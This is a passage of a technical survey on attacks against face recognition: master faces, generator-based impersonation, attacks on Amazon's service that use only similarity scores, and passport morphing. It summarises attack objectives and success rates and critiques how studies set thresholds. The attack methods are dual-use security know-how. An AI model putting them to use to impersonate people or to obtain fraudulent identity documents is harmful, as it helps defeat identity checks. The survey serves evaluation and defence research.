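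To cover more people, they found one master face, removed everyone it matched, and searched again for a face that matched the rest. The nine faces found this way together covered 63.9% of LFW with Dlib, 44.2% with SphereFace and 43.8% with FaceNet. Here the search used the whole dataset, so the faces were tested on the same people and recogniser used to find them. The figures show how well nine faces can be fitted to 5,749 known people, but are weaker evidence of how many new people they would match.

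A master face need not look like an average of the people it matches. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) made nine slightly altered copies of a photograph of Albert Einstein. The copies look identical to a human observer but match different groups of people, and together they covered more of LFW than the 43.8% that Shmelkin and colleagues had reported.

### Newer recognisers and 3D faces

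In a follow-up, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf (2022) repeated the nine-face search on three newer recognisers: MagFace and two versions of ElasticFace. They again optimised the faces on the recogniser under test and on all the people in LFW, which is the best case for the attacker.

| Recogniser | Best single face | Nine faces together |
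|---|---|---|
| Dlib | 23.9% | 63.9% |
| SphereFace | 17.2% | 44.2% |
| FaceNet | 15.9% | 43.8% |
| MagFace | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| ElasticFace-Arc | 1.1% | 6.9% |
| ElasticFace-Cos | 1.2% | 6.4% |

All the recognisers except Dlib had a false match rate (FMR) of about 0.1%, so the faces of nine random strangers would together match about 0.9% of people. The attacker still had a seven- to tenfold advantage against the newer recognisers, compared with nearly fiftyfold against FaceNet and SphereFace.

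Friedlander and colleagues also tested nine master faces on people left out of the search, using photographs from Racial Faces in the Wild sampled to reflect the world's ethnic mix. Together, the nine faces matched 84.8% of these people with Dlib, 14.7% with MagFace and 6% to 7% with ElasticFace. The thresholds were again set at the equal error rate, which was about 4% for Dlib and 0.3% to 0.4% for the newer recognisers. The faces of nine strangers would match roughly 31% of people with Dlib, 3.5% with MagFace and 2.7% with ElasticFace, so on the newer recognisers the master faces matched about two to four times as many people as strangers' faces would. With ElasticFace, the share of people they matched was about half the share among those used in the search.

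The study also tested two recognisers that compare the 3D shape of faces, using 116 people from the Texas 3D Face Recognition Database. StyleGAN2 generates only 2D images, so the researchers used a second network to estimate a 3D face from each one. Six generated faces together matched 53 people (45.7%) on one recogniser, and nine matched 59 (50.9%) on the other, FR3DNet. When a face had to match on both FaceNet in 2D and FR3DNet in 3D, nine faces together matched 67 people (57.8%).

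The search used all 116 people, and a few dozen matches can come from fitting a small group closely. The equal-error thresholds also made matching easier on the first recogniser, where six strangers' faces would already match about 20% of people. On FR3DNet, nine strangers' faces would match about 8%, so the master faces did much better than chance there, at least for people they had been fitted to.

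### The published faces on other recognisers

Terhörst and colleagues ran the master faces printed in the earlier papers through six recognisers published between 2019 and 2021, including ArcFace, MagFace and ElasticFace. They tested the faces on all 13,000 or so photographs in LFW and on two other datasets, Adience and ColorFERET, which together contain another 40,000. The searches that produced the master faces had not used any of these recognisers.

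At an FMR of 0.1%, each master face matched on average between 0.01% and 0.31% of the people, which is no better than a random stranger's face would do. Terhörst and colleagues counted a person as matched if any of that person's photographs matched. Adience and ColorFERET have about a dozen photographs per person, so a random stranger's face could be expected to match up to about 1% of the people there. The 0.31% figure is also doubtful, because the same row of results gives only 0.19% at a looser threshold, and loosening a threshold cannot reduce the number of matches.

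The master faces did no better on LFW than on the other datasets, although both groups had used much of LFW in their searches. Having searched with images of the same people evidently helped little when the recogniser was not one used in the search. Friedlander and colleagues accept that master faces transfer poorly.

The test used only pictures that were made for older recognisers and copied from published papers, and nobody checked that the copies still worked on those older recognisers. It shows that these pictures don't work on the six newer recognisers, but not whether someone could make better ones.

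### How much could a perfect master face cover?

Terhörst and colleagues approached the question theoretically by imagining a recogniser that separates everybody perfectly. Each person's embedding is a point on a sphere of radius 1 in *d* dimensions. Two embeddings match if the straight-line distance between them is at most *r*, so different people must be more than *r* apart. The *capacity* is the greatest number of people who fit on the sphere under this rule. The *coverage* is the greatest number who fit within distance *r* of one point, the master face, while remaining more than *r* from one another. Coverage divided by capacity is the largest share of people that a master face could match.

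They calculated both numbers by computer for 3 to 10 dimensions and fitted formulas to the results. For capacity the formula is

capacity = exp[d(0.993 − 0.436r) + 3.701 − 3.706r]

The coverage formula contains an S-shaped function of *r* that equals one half at *r* = 1. At that threshold, where matching embeddings are at most 60 degrees apart, the two formulas become

capacity = exp(0.557d − 0.005)

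coverage = 0.067d³ + 4.444

In 10 dimensions, the capacity is exp(5.565), or about 261 people, and the coverage is about 71, so a perfect master face could match about 27% of everyone. In 128 dimensions, the length of Dlib's embeddings, the coverage rises to about 140,000, but the capacity rises to about 9 × 10³⁰. The share falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶, effectively nobody, because capacity grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while the fitted coverage grows only with the cube of that number.

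The direction of this result is sound, because the region within a fixed distance of one point takes up a rapidly shrinking share of a sphere as dimensions are added. The number itself means little, because it is extrapolated from 10 dimensions to 128, and Terhörst and colleagues advise using the formulas only for a general idea of the magnitudes. The formulas fit poorly even within the range they were fitted to. In three dimensions at *r* = 1, they give a capacity of about five and a coverage of about six, so the master face would match more people than the sphere could hold. The sphere's actual capacity is 12 people, placed at the corners of an icosahedron.

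The assumption of perfect separation is a bigger problem. A recogniser that kept all different people more than *r* apart would have an FMR of zero, but real systems use a threshold at which some strangers match. Master faces depend on different people lying close together, which the calculation rules out. The argument therefore describes a limit that recognisers may approach as they improve, and does not estimate how vulnerable they are now.

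### A test on current recognisers

Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a more successful attempt in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*. They searched the embedding space, instead of StyleGAN's latent space, for a set of points that together cover the most people, and then reconstructed a face from each point. Shmelkin and colleagues had tried a similar approach with Dlib. Nine points covered about 92% of the LFW embeddings, but the faces reconstructed from them were poor, and the best one matched only about 2% of people. Reconstruction methods have since improved.

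Paik and colleagues targeted ElasticFace, ArcFace, AdaFace and Amazon's commercial face comparison service. They assume an attacker who knows which commercial service a system relies on and buys access to the same service. The attacker can then use it to compare public photographs and learn how its embeddings are distributed, without accessing the target system. This cost about $100 for Amazon's service. The table gives the share of LFW photographs that matched at least one of the attacker's pictures.

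| Amazon's FMR | Pictures tried | Random strangers | Master faces | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.49% | 1.37% | 2.8 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 2.92% | 5.22% | 1.8 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.049% | 0.143% | 2.9 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.294% | 0.817% | 2.8 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.007% | 0.046% | 6.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 0.041% | 0.114% | 2.8 times |

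The advantage was usually larger on the three open recognisers, and reached 9.5 times for five pictures on ElasticFace at the strictest setting. Such high ratios come from very few matches. Even if the test had used all 13,233 photographs in LFW, a match rate of 0.046% would mean only six matches. The absolute rates matter more to an attacker. On Amazon's service, at an FMR of one in 10,000, five master faces would match only about one in every 700 photographs.

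Some of the people in the test may not have been new either. Paik and colleagues chose their points using MS1MV3, a collection of 93,431 people. It comes from the same source as MS1MV2, which includes nearly half the people in LFW. Any overlap probably matters little for pictures meant to cover thousands of people, but removing it would have made the test cleaner.

The study also revises the conclusion that master faces work only on the recogniser they were made for. Paik and colleagues used their own recogniser to make faces and tested them on the three open ones. At an FMR of one in 1,000, these faces did 1.9 to 5.1 times as well as strangers' faces. On Amazon's service they ranged from slightly worse than strangers' faces to twice as good, which is why buying access to the service helped.

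The faces made for Amazon's service look like white men, but they also matched women and people of other origins. Paik and colleagues attribute the faces' appearance to the reconstruction method, which builds faces from web photographs in which white men are over-represented. A guard who compared the picture with the account holder would often see that they were different people, even when the recogniser matched them.

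A small advantage matters more when a system searches many enrolled people instead of checking one, because each enrolled person is another chance of a match. If 1,000 people are enrolled, Amazon's false match rate is set at one in 10,000 and the comparisons are independent, five pictures of strangers would produce a match about 39% of the time, and five master faces about 76%.

These results are for image files. Paik and colleagues did not attack any system in use, where limits on attempts and liveness checks may stop the pictures. Nguyen and colleagues photographed two of their master faces on paper and on a laptop screen, and in 19 of 24 tests the photographs still matched a larger share of people than the ordinary false match rate (FMR). However, their recognisers could not detect presentation attacks and already accepted about one in ten strangers at the thresholds used.

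## Can a generated face be made to match a chosen person?

Targeted impersonation is aimed at one chosen person, whereas a master face succeeds if it matches anybody. The attacker wants a picture that a recogniser accepts as the chosen person but in which a human viewer sees somebody else, either the attacker, slightly altered, or an invented stranger. The picture's embedding has to lie close to the chosen person's, so the attacker has to supply the generator with information about the target, usually a photograph and sometimes only a list of similarity scores. *AdvBiom* (2023), a study of attacks on biometric matchers, notes that hiding one's own identity is generally easier than taking on someone else's.

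### Changing pixels or changing the face

The older approach alters a photograph's pixels directly. Researchers usually limit how far each colour value can change, for example to 16 steps on a 255-step scale, and within that limit move each pixel in whichever direction raises the score. An attack through a generator adjusts a latent code instead, so the change appears as a different eyebrow, skin tone or shadow.

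The same general objective describes both. With *M* for the recogniser, *x′* for the altered image and *t* for a photograph of the target, the attacker tries to minimise

[1 − cos(M(x′), M(t))] + λ × (penalty for an unnatural picture)

The first term measures identity and reaches zero when the two embeddings point the same way. The second term penalizes unrealistic images, and λ sets how much of the match the attacker will give up for a more natural picture. A pixel attack can use the cap instead of the penalty. A generator trained on faces already provides some realism, because most of its latent codes produce plausible faces.

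*AdvFaces* (2019) combined the two approaches by training a GAN to generate a faint mask of pixel changes, which the attacker adds to a photograph. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) writes the AdvFaces objective as the sum of three terms: a discriminator's realism score, the identity term, and a penalty on the size of the change.

An attacker without access to the target recogniser has to develop changes on their own recogniser, called a surrogate, and rely on them transferring to the target. *Adv-Attribute* states that pixel changes transfer poorly and proposes changing facial attributes instead. The usual explanation for poor transfer is overfitting. Recognisers respond differently to odd pixel patterns, and an unrestricted search finds patterns that work only on the surrogate. Separately trained recognisers should agree more about eyebrows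 and noses, since they all learnt from photographs of faces. Restricting the search to plausible faces should therefore favour changes that also work on other recognisers.

### Patches and makeup

In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation. They confined the changes to a patch shaped like glasses frames, and filled it either with freely chosen pixels or with part of a StyleGAN2 picture. The pixel patches did seem to overfit, since their success on other recognisers first rose and then fell as the researchers allowed larger changes.

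They then compared StyleGAN2 generators trained on faces, trained on cars, and not trained at all. The table gives the share of 400 celebrity pairs in which the patch made one person match the other. The researchers optimised every patch except the pasted one on ArcFace, so the last two columns measure transfer to other models.

| Content of the patch | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
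| The target's own eye region, pasted in | 47.3% | 37.0% | 30.0% |
| Pixels, starting from the attacker's photograph | 100% | 36.8% | 27.3% |
| Pixels, starting from the target's photograph | 100% | 49.8% | 34.3% |
| StyleGAN2, untrained | 26.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| StyleGAN2, trained on cars | 98.5% | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | 100% | 58.3% | 46.3% |

The car generator's patches fooled ArcFace almost every time but transferred much worse than plain pixels, so the advantage comes from the resemblance to faces, not from using a generator. As a baseline, the first row shows that pasting in the target's eye region without optimisation worked about as well on the unseen recognisers as the ordinary pixel attack. The pasted patch matched 24.3% of pairs on Face++ and 9.0% on Aliyun, both commercial services, compared with 34.3% and 17.0% for the face generator's patch.

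The choice of surrogate mattered too. When Xiao and colleagues optimised on FaceNet instead of ArcFace, the better pixel method beat the generator on CosFace, by 33.0% to 24.5%. The choice of latent space also mattered. A search in W+, the extended space in which StyleGAN can reproduce almost any photograph, matched 57.5% of pairs on CosFace. A search among the original random codes *z* matched 11.3%, and did poorly even on ArcFace, where it had full access. The generator's ordinary faces evidently leave too little freedom to imitate one person's features around another person's eyes.

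These figures are for image files, at thresholds chosen to give each open recogniser its best accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). In a small physical test, one volunteer wore printed eyeglass frames designed for three targets. The generator's frames gave a higher similarity to the target than pixel frames in five of six comparisons. Xiao and colleagues reported only average similarities, not the share of video frames that passed a threshold, so the test does not show how often the disguise would have worked.

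Yin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adv-Makeup*, replaced the patch with less conspicuous eye shadow, which a generator paints onto the attacker's photograph. A discriminator compares the result with photographs of real eye makeup, while other loss terms blend it into the surrounding skin and pull the face's embedding towards the target's. To encourage transfer, each training step improves the makeup on several recognisers and checks the improvement on one left out. The attacker needs a photograph of the target and some surrogate recognisers, but no access to the recogniser under attack. Yin and colleagues tested the makeup on each of four recognisers, using the other three as surrogates, and it transferred better than the seven methods they compared it with. They also tried it physically against two commercial services. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition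 Systems* (2024) describes related studies in which makeup artists copied computer-designed makeup onto real faces by hand.

### What a success rate counts

Adv-Makeup's way of testing outlasted its eye shadow. Yin and colleagues define the attack success rate as

success rate = (pairs with cos(M(x′), M(t)) > τ) / (pairs tried)

where τ is the recogniser's threshold. The formula leaves out several things that matter. It compares the altered picture with *t*, the same photograph the attack aimed at, whereas a real system will often hold a different photograph of the target. It also does not record whether a human viewer would still take the picture for somebody else.

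The threshold matters most. Yin and colleagues set theirs to accept 1% of strangers, which is 10,000 times as lenient as NIST's default of one in a million. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) reviewed the evaluation methods of 13 attacks and found that ten used the same four threshold values, copied from Yin and colleagues, and that these values often accept more than 1% of strangers. The values suit faces that software has straightened and cropped in the standard way, but many of the later studies shrink the whole photograph instead. A recogniser scores whole photographs of different people as more similar because they share framing and background. On such images, the copied thresholds accepted between 2.3% and 5.4% of strangers.

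A threshold that is too low makes impersonation look more successful. Parlayıcı and colleagues reran two published makeup attacks, AMT-GAN, which uses a GAN, and DiffAM, which uses a diffusion model. When they used thresholds that actually accepted 1% of strangers, AMT-GAN's success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%. Even before this correction, their DiffAM results were far below the 75.79% reported in the DiffAM paper, and they could not explain the gap. Published success rates are also hard to compare. Two papers that tested the same method on the same dataset, at the same nominal thresholds, reported rates that differed by up to 23.7 percentage points on a single recogniser.

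### A diffusion model in place of the GAN

*DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) reports one of the highest success rates on this kind of test. Its generator is Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model. It compresses the attacker's photograph into a latent image, adds some noise, and then removes the noise to produce a new version. For each pair of attacker and target, the method keeps the main model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters to move the new version towards the target's identity.

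The objective has three terms. The first pulls the new embedding towards the target's until it passes the threshold, the second keeps it on a straight path from the attacker's embedding to the target's, and the third penalises any remaining similarity to the attacker. There is no separate term for realism, so the method relies on the diffusion model's training and on starting from a real photograph to keep the picture natural.

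Like Adv-Makeup, DiffAttack requires three surrogate recognisers and a photograph of the target, but no access to the fourth recogniser, on which the researchers test the result. They paired 1,000 photographs from each of two datasets, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, with five targets per dataset. The tests used only image files, and an attack counted as a success if the similarity exceeded a threshold with a nominal false match rate (FMR) of 1%.

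| Recogniser under attack | Unaltered photographs (FFHQ / CelebA-HQ) | DiffAttack (FFHQ / CelebA-HQ) |
|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 3.2% / 2.1% | 87.7% / 89.5% |
| IRSE50 | 2.2% / 5.6% | 93.5% / 93.7% |
| MobileFace | 4.9% / 13.6% | 94.2% / 95.0% |
| FaceNet | 2.1% / 0.8% | 62.6% / 62.6% |
| Mean of all eight | 4.31% | 84.86% |

The 84.86% figure is an average over very different recognisers. IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace belong to the same family, so the surrogates for an attack on any one of them include the other two. An attack on FaceNet uses no surrogates from FaceNet's family, so the 62.6% result on FaceNet is the better guide to how the attack would do against an unfamiliar recogniser. Two rival methods did slightly better on FaceNet, but not on average.

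The unaltered photographs matched the targets 4.31% of the time on average, although the nominal rate for strangers was 1%. With only five targets per dataset, chance resemblance could explain part of the difference. The inherited thresholds are another likely cause. Ahmadieh and Karimian say they follow the configuration of three earlier attacks, Adv-Attribute, Adv-Diffusion and Adv-CPG, and Parlayıcı and colleagues list the last two among those that copied the four values. Nobody has rescored DiffAttack with corrected thresholds, so the size of any inflation is unknown, but the gap between 4% and 85% is too wide for the thresholds to explain fully.

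Ahmadieh and Karimian describe the pictures as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but they did not test this with human viewers. Of the six methods they compared, DiffAttack ranked first on preserved structure and second to last on two other measures of image quality. One of these, the signal-to-noise ratio, corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 15 steps on the 255-step scale, so the pictures differ visibly in places. *Adv-TGD* (2026), an earlier attack by the same researchers, adds text guidance and uses the same kind of test.

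### A face from 100 scores

The attacks so far start from a photograph of somebody else and hide the target's identity in it. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) generates a new face instead. The attacker chooses a visible attribute for the face. For example, the method can produce a male face that a recogniser accepts as a particular woman.

The method depends on how recognisers arrange faces on the 512-dimensional sphere of embeddings. Suppose someone embeds tens of thousands of photographs of men and finds the 100 directions in which the embeddings vary most. Mixtures of these directions, scaled to length 1, form a smaller sphere within the large one. Kim and colleagues call it an *attributed subsphere* because faces reconstructed from points on it nearly all look male. They checked this by blending between points and viewing the faces, and did the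 same for women and for several racial groups.

A woman's embedding normally lies off the male subsphere, but some point on the subsphere is nearest to it. For a randomly chosen direction in *d* dimensions and a subsphere built from *k* directions, the average squared cosine between the two is

E[cos² θ] = k / d

With *k* = 100 and *d* = 512, the typical cosine is √(100/512), or about 0.44. One ArcFace recogniser in the study is most accurate on LFW with a threshold of 0.24. The nearest point therefore passes this threshold easily, and a face reconstructed from it can look male and still match the woman.

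An attacker cannot see a commercial service's embeddings but does receive a score for each comparison. Kim and colleagues (2025) prepare 100 reference faces that span the subsphere and compare each one with the target's photograph. The 100 scores locate the target relative to the reference faces. They then find the corresponding point in their own recogniser and reconstruct a face from it. This works because separately trained recognisers place faces in similar positions relative to one another.

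All the information about the target comes from those 100 scores. The attack is "non-adaptive" because the reference faces are fixed in advance, so the attacker can submit them together as a single query. In preparation, the attacker also has to compare the reference faces with one another on the same service. These 4,950 comparisons are not included in the 100, but they do not involve the target, and their results can be reused for any number of targets.

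To measure how much the scores contribute, Kim and colleagues also made faces without them, using only their own recogniser and the target's photograph. On CelebA-HQ targets, 22% to 63% of these faces matched on Amazon's CompareFaces service at its default threshold, depending on the attribute, compared with 92% to 99% of the faces made with the scores.

They counted success more strictly than the earlier studies. The target must lack the chosen attribute, the generated face must match the target, and an automatic classifier must find the attribute in the generated face. The next table gives the results on CompareFaces at the default threshold of 0.8 and at the 0.99 that Amazon recommends for law enforcement. FairFace is a set of photographs balanced by race.

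| Targets | Generated faces | Success at 0.8 | Success at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in FairFace | Male | 93.87% | 13.70% |
| Men in FairFace | Female | 91.00% | 12.33% |
| Women in LFW | Male | 91.45% | 5.95% |
| Men in LFW | Female | 86.46% | 4.51% |

A male face passed as about 939 of every 1,000 women in FairFace at the default threshold and about 137 at the stricter one. The pictures were the same in both cases, but the stricter threshold requires closer embeddings. A success rate is therefore of little use for judging the danger to a bank or a border control unless the threshold is also given.

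The figures in the table come from an older reconstruction network. Arc2Face, a diffusion model, produces sharper and more realistic faces, but they matched less often. Its success rate was between 67% and 84% at the default threshold and at most 3.3% at 0.99.

These rates are for image files sent to Amazon's service. Kim and colleagues also generated faces to match their own, uploaded them to dating apps as profile pictures, and then passed the apps' live face checks in person. An impersonator who does this needs a false picture that matches their own face, so they already have access to all the photographs of the target they need.

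### Passing stricter thresholds

A year later, researchers in the same university department removed much of the protection that the strict threshold had given. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) started from a 2024 attack that also used 100 scores, and measured where that attack lost accuracy. The cosine similarity between the target and the reconstructed face averaged 0.33, but a match at an FMR of one in a million required about 0.52.

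The researchers then ran idealised tests that removed the sources of error one by one. When the attacker and the target used the same recogniser, the average rose to 0.46. With a perfect reconstruction as well, it reached 0.53. When they also chose the 100 directions to capture as much as possible of how real faces vary, it reached 0.64, and more than 97% of the faces passed. So 100 scores can hold enough information about a person for a generated face to pass a very strict threshold, provided that the attacker loses little of it.

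The full attack reduces all three errors without removing them. The table compares it with the 2024 attack, which the researchers reran on the same version of Amazon's service. The targets are photographs from LFW, and the thresholds are on Amazon's scale of 0 to 100.

| Amazon's threshold | 2024 attack | 2026 attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (default) | 21.13% | 99.90% |
| 90 | 9.27% | 99.83% |
| 99 (law enforcement) | 0.33% | 92.80% |

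On three open recognisers, at an FMR of one in a million, the attack's success rate ranged from 32.6% to 89.3%. It was lowest on the recogniser whose design and training data differed most from the attacker's own. Even that rate is more than 300,000 times what a random stranger would achieve.

This attacker doesn't need a photograph of the target or to know who the target is. The attack needs only the scores that the system returns when it compares the 100 faces with the enrolled one, so it would not get them from a system that returns just "match" or "no match". The criterion for success is also looser than in the 2025 study, because a picture only has to match. Kim and colleagues (2026) show examples that look unlike their targets, but they set no requirement on appearance. The pictures are only 128 by 128 pixels, and when Arc2Face produced larger ones, success at 99 fell to 53.9%. All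 the tests used image files.

An attacker also needs more scores when the threshold is higher. At thresholds of 80 and 90, success on Amazon's service approached 100% with 60 comparisons. At 99, success stayed low until about 50 comparisons and then rose steeply.

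## Can a blend of two faces match both people?

A morph of two people's faces has to get past the authorities only once, whereas an impersonator has to present a false face at every check. An accomplice with a clean record could apply for a passport using a photo that blends their own face with a wanted person's. If the passport office accepts the photo, the passport is genuine and either of them can travel on it. At the border, the wanted person shows the camera their own living face, so a liveness check does not stop them.

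Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni described this attack in 2014 in *The Magic Passport*. It works where applicants supply their own photographs. *Can GAN Generated Morphs Threaten Face Recognition Systems Equally as Landmark Based Morphs?* (Venkatesh, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lists New Zealand, Estonia and Ireland as countries that accept digital uploads for renewals. Elsewhere applicants often hand in a print, which the office scans. In NIST's guidance on the problem, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, Ngan and Grother (2025) write that nobody knows how common morphs are. They cite cases from Slovenia and a photomontage that activists got into a passport in 2018.

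### Blending pixels and blending codes

The older method uses landmarks, which are matching points on both faces, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Software marks these points and divides each face into triangles between them. It moves both sets of points to their average positions, stretches the triangles to fit, and averages the colours pixel by pixel. Where the two faces don't line up, typically around the irises, nostrils and hair, the morph shows double edges that a careful attacker retouches.

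Venkatesh and colleagues averaged latent codes instead. For each photograph they searched for a StyleGAN code that reproduces it, a step known as inversion. They then gave the generator the midpoint:

w_M = ½(w₁ + w₂)

Averaging the latent codes of two faces produces a clean portrait of 1024 by 1024 pixels, because the generator draws one face with one set of edges. But a recogniser may not match the portrait to either person. A latent code describes the whole picture, including hair, skin and lighting, and the search for each code minimised visual differences from the photograph without measuring identity. Each reproduced face may therefore already differ from the real person before averaging. Equal steps in the latent space also need not produce equal steps in the embedding, so the halfway face's embedding can be far from both people's. Sarkar, Korshunov and colleagues (2022) found in *Are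 GAN-based Morphs Threatening Face Recognition?* that recognisers tend to treat such a face as a new identity. A landmark morph avoids this problem because it still contains pixels from both photographs.

Zhang, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *MIPGAN*, tried to correct the drift. Their method starts from the averaged code and adjusts it over 150 steps, using ArcFace to measure identity. If *v₁*, *v₂* and *v_M* are the embeddings of the two people and the morph, two of its four loss terms are

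identity loss = ½[(1 − cos(v₁, v_M)) + (1 − cos(v₂, v_M))]

difference loss = |cos(v₁, v_M) − cos(v₂, v_M)|

The first term pulls the morph towards both people, and the second penalises it for being closer to one than the other. The remaining two compare the morph's appearance with both photographs.

Zhang and colleagues also removed the terms one at a time. Without the identity loss, the share of successful attempts fell from 85.9% to 62.2% on ArcFace, but only from 84.7% to 78.1% on a commercial recogniser from Cognitec. The ArcFace figure overstates the method's success because ArcFace had guided the search. Plain averaging had succeeded in 41.5% of attempts on Cognitec, so most of the improvement there came from parts of the method other than the identity loss. Removing the term that compares image features had the largest effect, reducing success on Cognitec to 21.4%.

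### What counts as a match with both

A morph that matches only one contributor is useless as a shared passport photograph. If *s₁* and *s₂* are its similarity scores with new photographs of the two people, and τ is the threshold, it succeeds when

min(s₁, s₂) > τ

The usual measure is the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), the share of morphs that match both people. When each person has several photographs, a common version uses each person's best score. Venkatesh and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, the fully mated rate (FMMPMR), which counts every attempt separately and requires both people to match in that attempt.

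This example uses three invented morphs of persons A and B, with two attempts each, at the threshold of 0.36 that Venkatesh and colleagues used for ArcFace.

| Morph | First attempt (A, B) | Second attempt (A, B) | Attempts on which both pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.41 | 2 of 2 |
| 2 | 0.55, 0.31 | 0.50, 0.39 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | 0.71, 0.22 | 0.68, 0.25 | 0 of 2 |

The MMPMR is two morphs out of three, or 67%, and the FMMPMR is three attempts out of six, or 50%. Morph 3 has the highest single score in the table and an average well above the threshold, but it fails because it is effectively a picture of A.

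### Three studies, two conclusions

Venkatesh and colleagues made 2,500 morphs with each method from portraits of 140 people in the FRGC research collection. Zhang and colleagues used the same number of people and morphs and tested five recognisers. Sarkar and colleagues made 1,222 morphs per method from the 102 people in the Face Research Lab London set (FRLL), and 529 from an older collection, FERET. All three studies set the false match rate (FMR) at 0.1%. The table gives the FMMPMR for the first two studies and the MMPMR for the third.

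| Study and photographs | Recogniser | Landmark | StyleGAN, averaged codes | MIPGAN-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh and colleagues, FRGC | ArcFace | 86.0% | 21.1% | not tested |
| Venkatesh and colleagues, FRGC | Cognitec | 98.9% | 41.5% | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues, FRGC | ArcFace | 98.0% | 57.0% | 86.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, FRGC | Cognitec | 98.8% | 41.5% | 81.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, FRGC | Neurotechnology | 95.4% | 29.4% | 31.5% |
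| Sarkar and colleagues, FRLL | ArcFace | 59.8% | 9.8% | 32.0% |
| Sarkar and colleagues, FRLL | FaceNet | 83.3% | 5.9% | 47.2% |
| Sarkar and colleagues, FERET | ArcFace | 34.6% | 2.4% | 26.0% |

The landmark morphs come first in every row. Zhang and colleagues also tried a second landmark method, with automatic retouching, but MIPGAN beat it on four of the five recognisers. For averaged StyleGAN codes, the two FRGC studies report the same Cognitec result to two decimal places, which suggests they tested the same morphs. Their ArcFace results are 21.1% and 57.0%, so the ArcFace model or its threshold probably changed between the studies.

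Zhang and colleagues concluded that MIPGAN poses a high threat to face recognition, but Sarkar and colleagues concluded that GAN morphs threaten recognisers less than landmark morphs do. Sarkar and colleagues were puzzled that their MIPGAN results differed from the original ones. The original code was not public, so they had written their own version, which differed in at least three ways. It searched in W, whereas the original appears to have used the extended space W+. Its generator lacked the original's extra training on FRGC, the collection used in the test. It also used a different recogniser to measure identity during the search.

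The choice of latent space probably explains a good deal. Colbois, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion*, averaged codes for the same pairs of people in W and in W+ and tested the morphs on ArcFace. The match rate on FRGC was 4.3% in W and 60.1% in W+, and on FRLL it was 1.1% and 62.6%. This fits Abdal and colleagues' finding that a search in W+ can reproduce pictures the generator never learnt, while a search in W gives poor likenesses. Sarkar and colleagues fairly object that W+ doesn't guarantee a realistic picture, but this concerns human viewers more than recognisers. Colbois and colleagues, who had the original code, confirm the extra training on FRGC, but their comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of other factors.

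### Starting from the embedding

Colbois and colleagues also reversed the procedure. They first calculated the embedding that an ideal morph should have, then reconstructed a face from it. For two embeddings *x₁* and *x₂* of length 1, the ideal is

x* = (x₁ + x₂) / ‖x₁ + x₂‖

If the cosine between the two people is *c*, the cosine between *x** and each of them is √((1 + c)/2). When the recogniser measures no similarity between the two people, *c* is 0 and the ideal morph scores 0.71 with both, about twice the ArcFace threshold of 0.36. A new photograph taken at the border would score lower than the one used in the blend, but the margin above the threshold is wide. Recognisers need that margin to accept the same person after years of ageing or in poor light.

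This may be why better recognisers have not solved the problem. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Mei Ngan of NIST showed a workshop in 2026 that the miss rates of leading developers' algorithms on ordinary photographs had fallen markedly in seven years, but that the algorithms had become little, if any, less vulnerable to morphs. Ngan hopes that recognisers able to tell twins apart would also resist morphs.

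Reconstruction from the ideal embedding worked well against face recognition systems. On FRGC, a network built to invert ElasticFace's embeddings produced morphs that matched both people on ArcFace 79.7% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the original MIPGAN, even though MIPGAN had used ArcFace in its search. Each morph took less than a second to make instead of 47 seconds. But the faces measured only 112 by 112 pixels and were blurry around the edges. A second version, which drew the face with StyleGAN in W, produced realistic morphs, but they matched both people only 16.5% of the time in the same test.

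Diffusion models have since narrowed the gap with landmark morphs. MorDIFF, published in 2023, averages the codes of two faces in a diffusion model. *Printed and Scanned* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026) compared it with five other methods on four modern recognisers, using morphs of people from FRLL. At a nominal FMR of 0.1%, MorDIFF's match rates ranged from 92% to 99%, compared with 90% to 99% for three landmark methods and 71% to 89% for MIPGAN.

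These rates are far higher than those Sarkar and colleagues reported for the same collection, perhaps partly because the two teams set their thresholds on different images. Sarkar and colleagues used the portraits under test, while Paulo and colleagues used Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). An FMR measured on LFW may not hold for uniformly lit portraits.

Newer methods also produce better-looking morphs. In *StableMorph*, Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) adapted Stable Diffusion to each of two people using one photograph of each, averaged the two sets of changes, and guided the generator with a blend of the two people's embeddings. They scored each morph by how many attempts and how many of four recognisers it could pass. StableMorph did slightly worse than earlier methods on FRLL, but on FRGC its success fell less as the number of recognisers rose. It produces the whole head and shoulders,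 as a passport photograph requires. Its FRLL morphs averaged 96.5 on an automatic sharpness scale, about the same as real photographs and well above MIPGAN-I's 58.4.

### Finding a morph from one photograph

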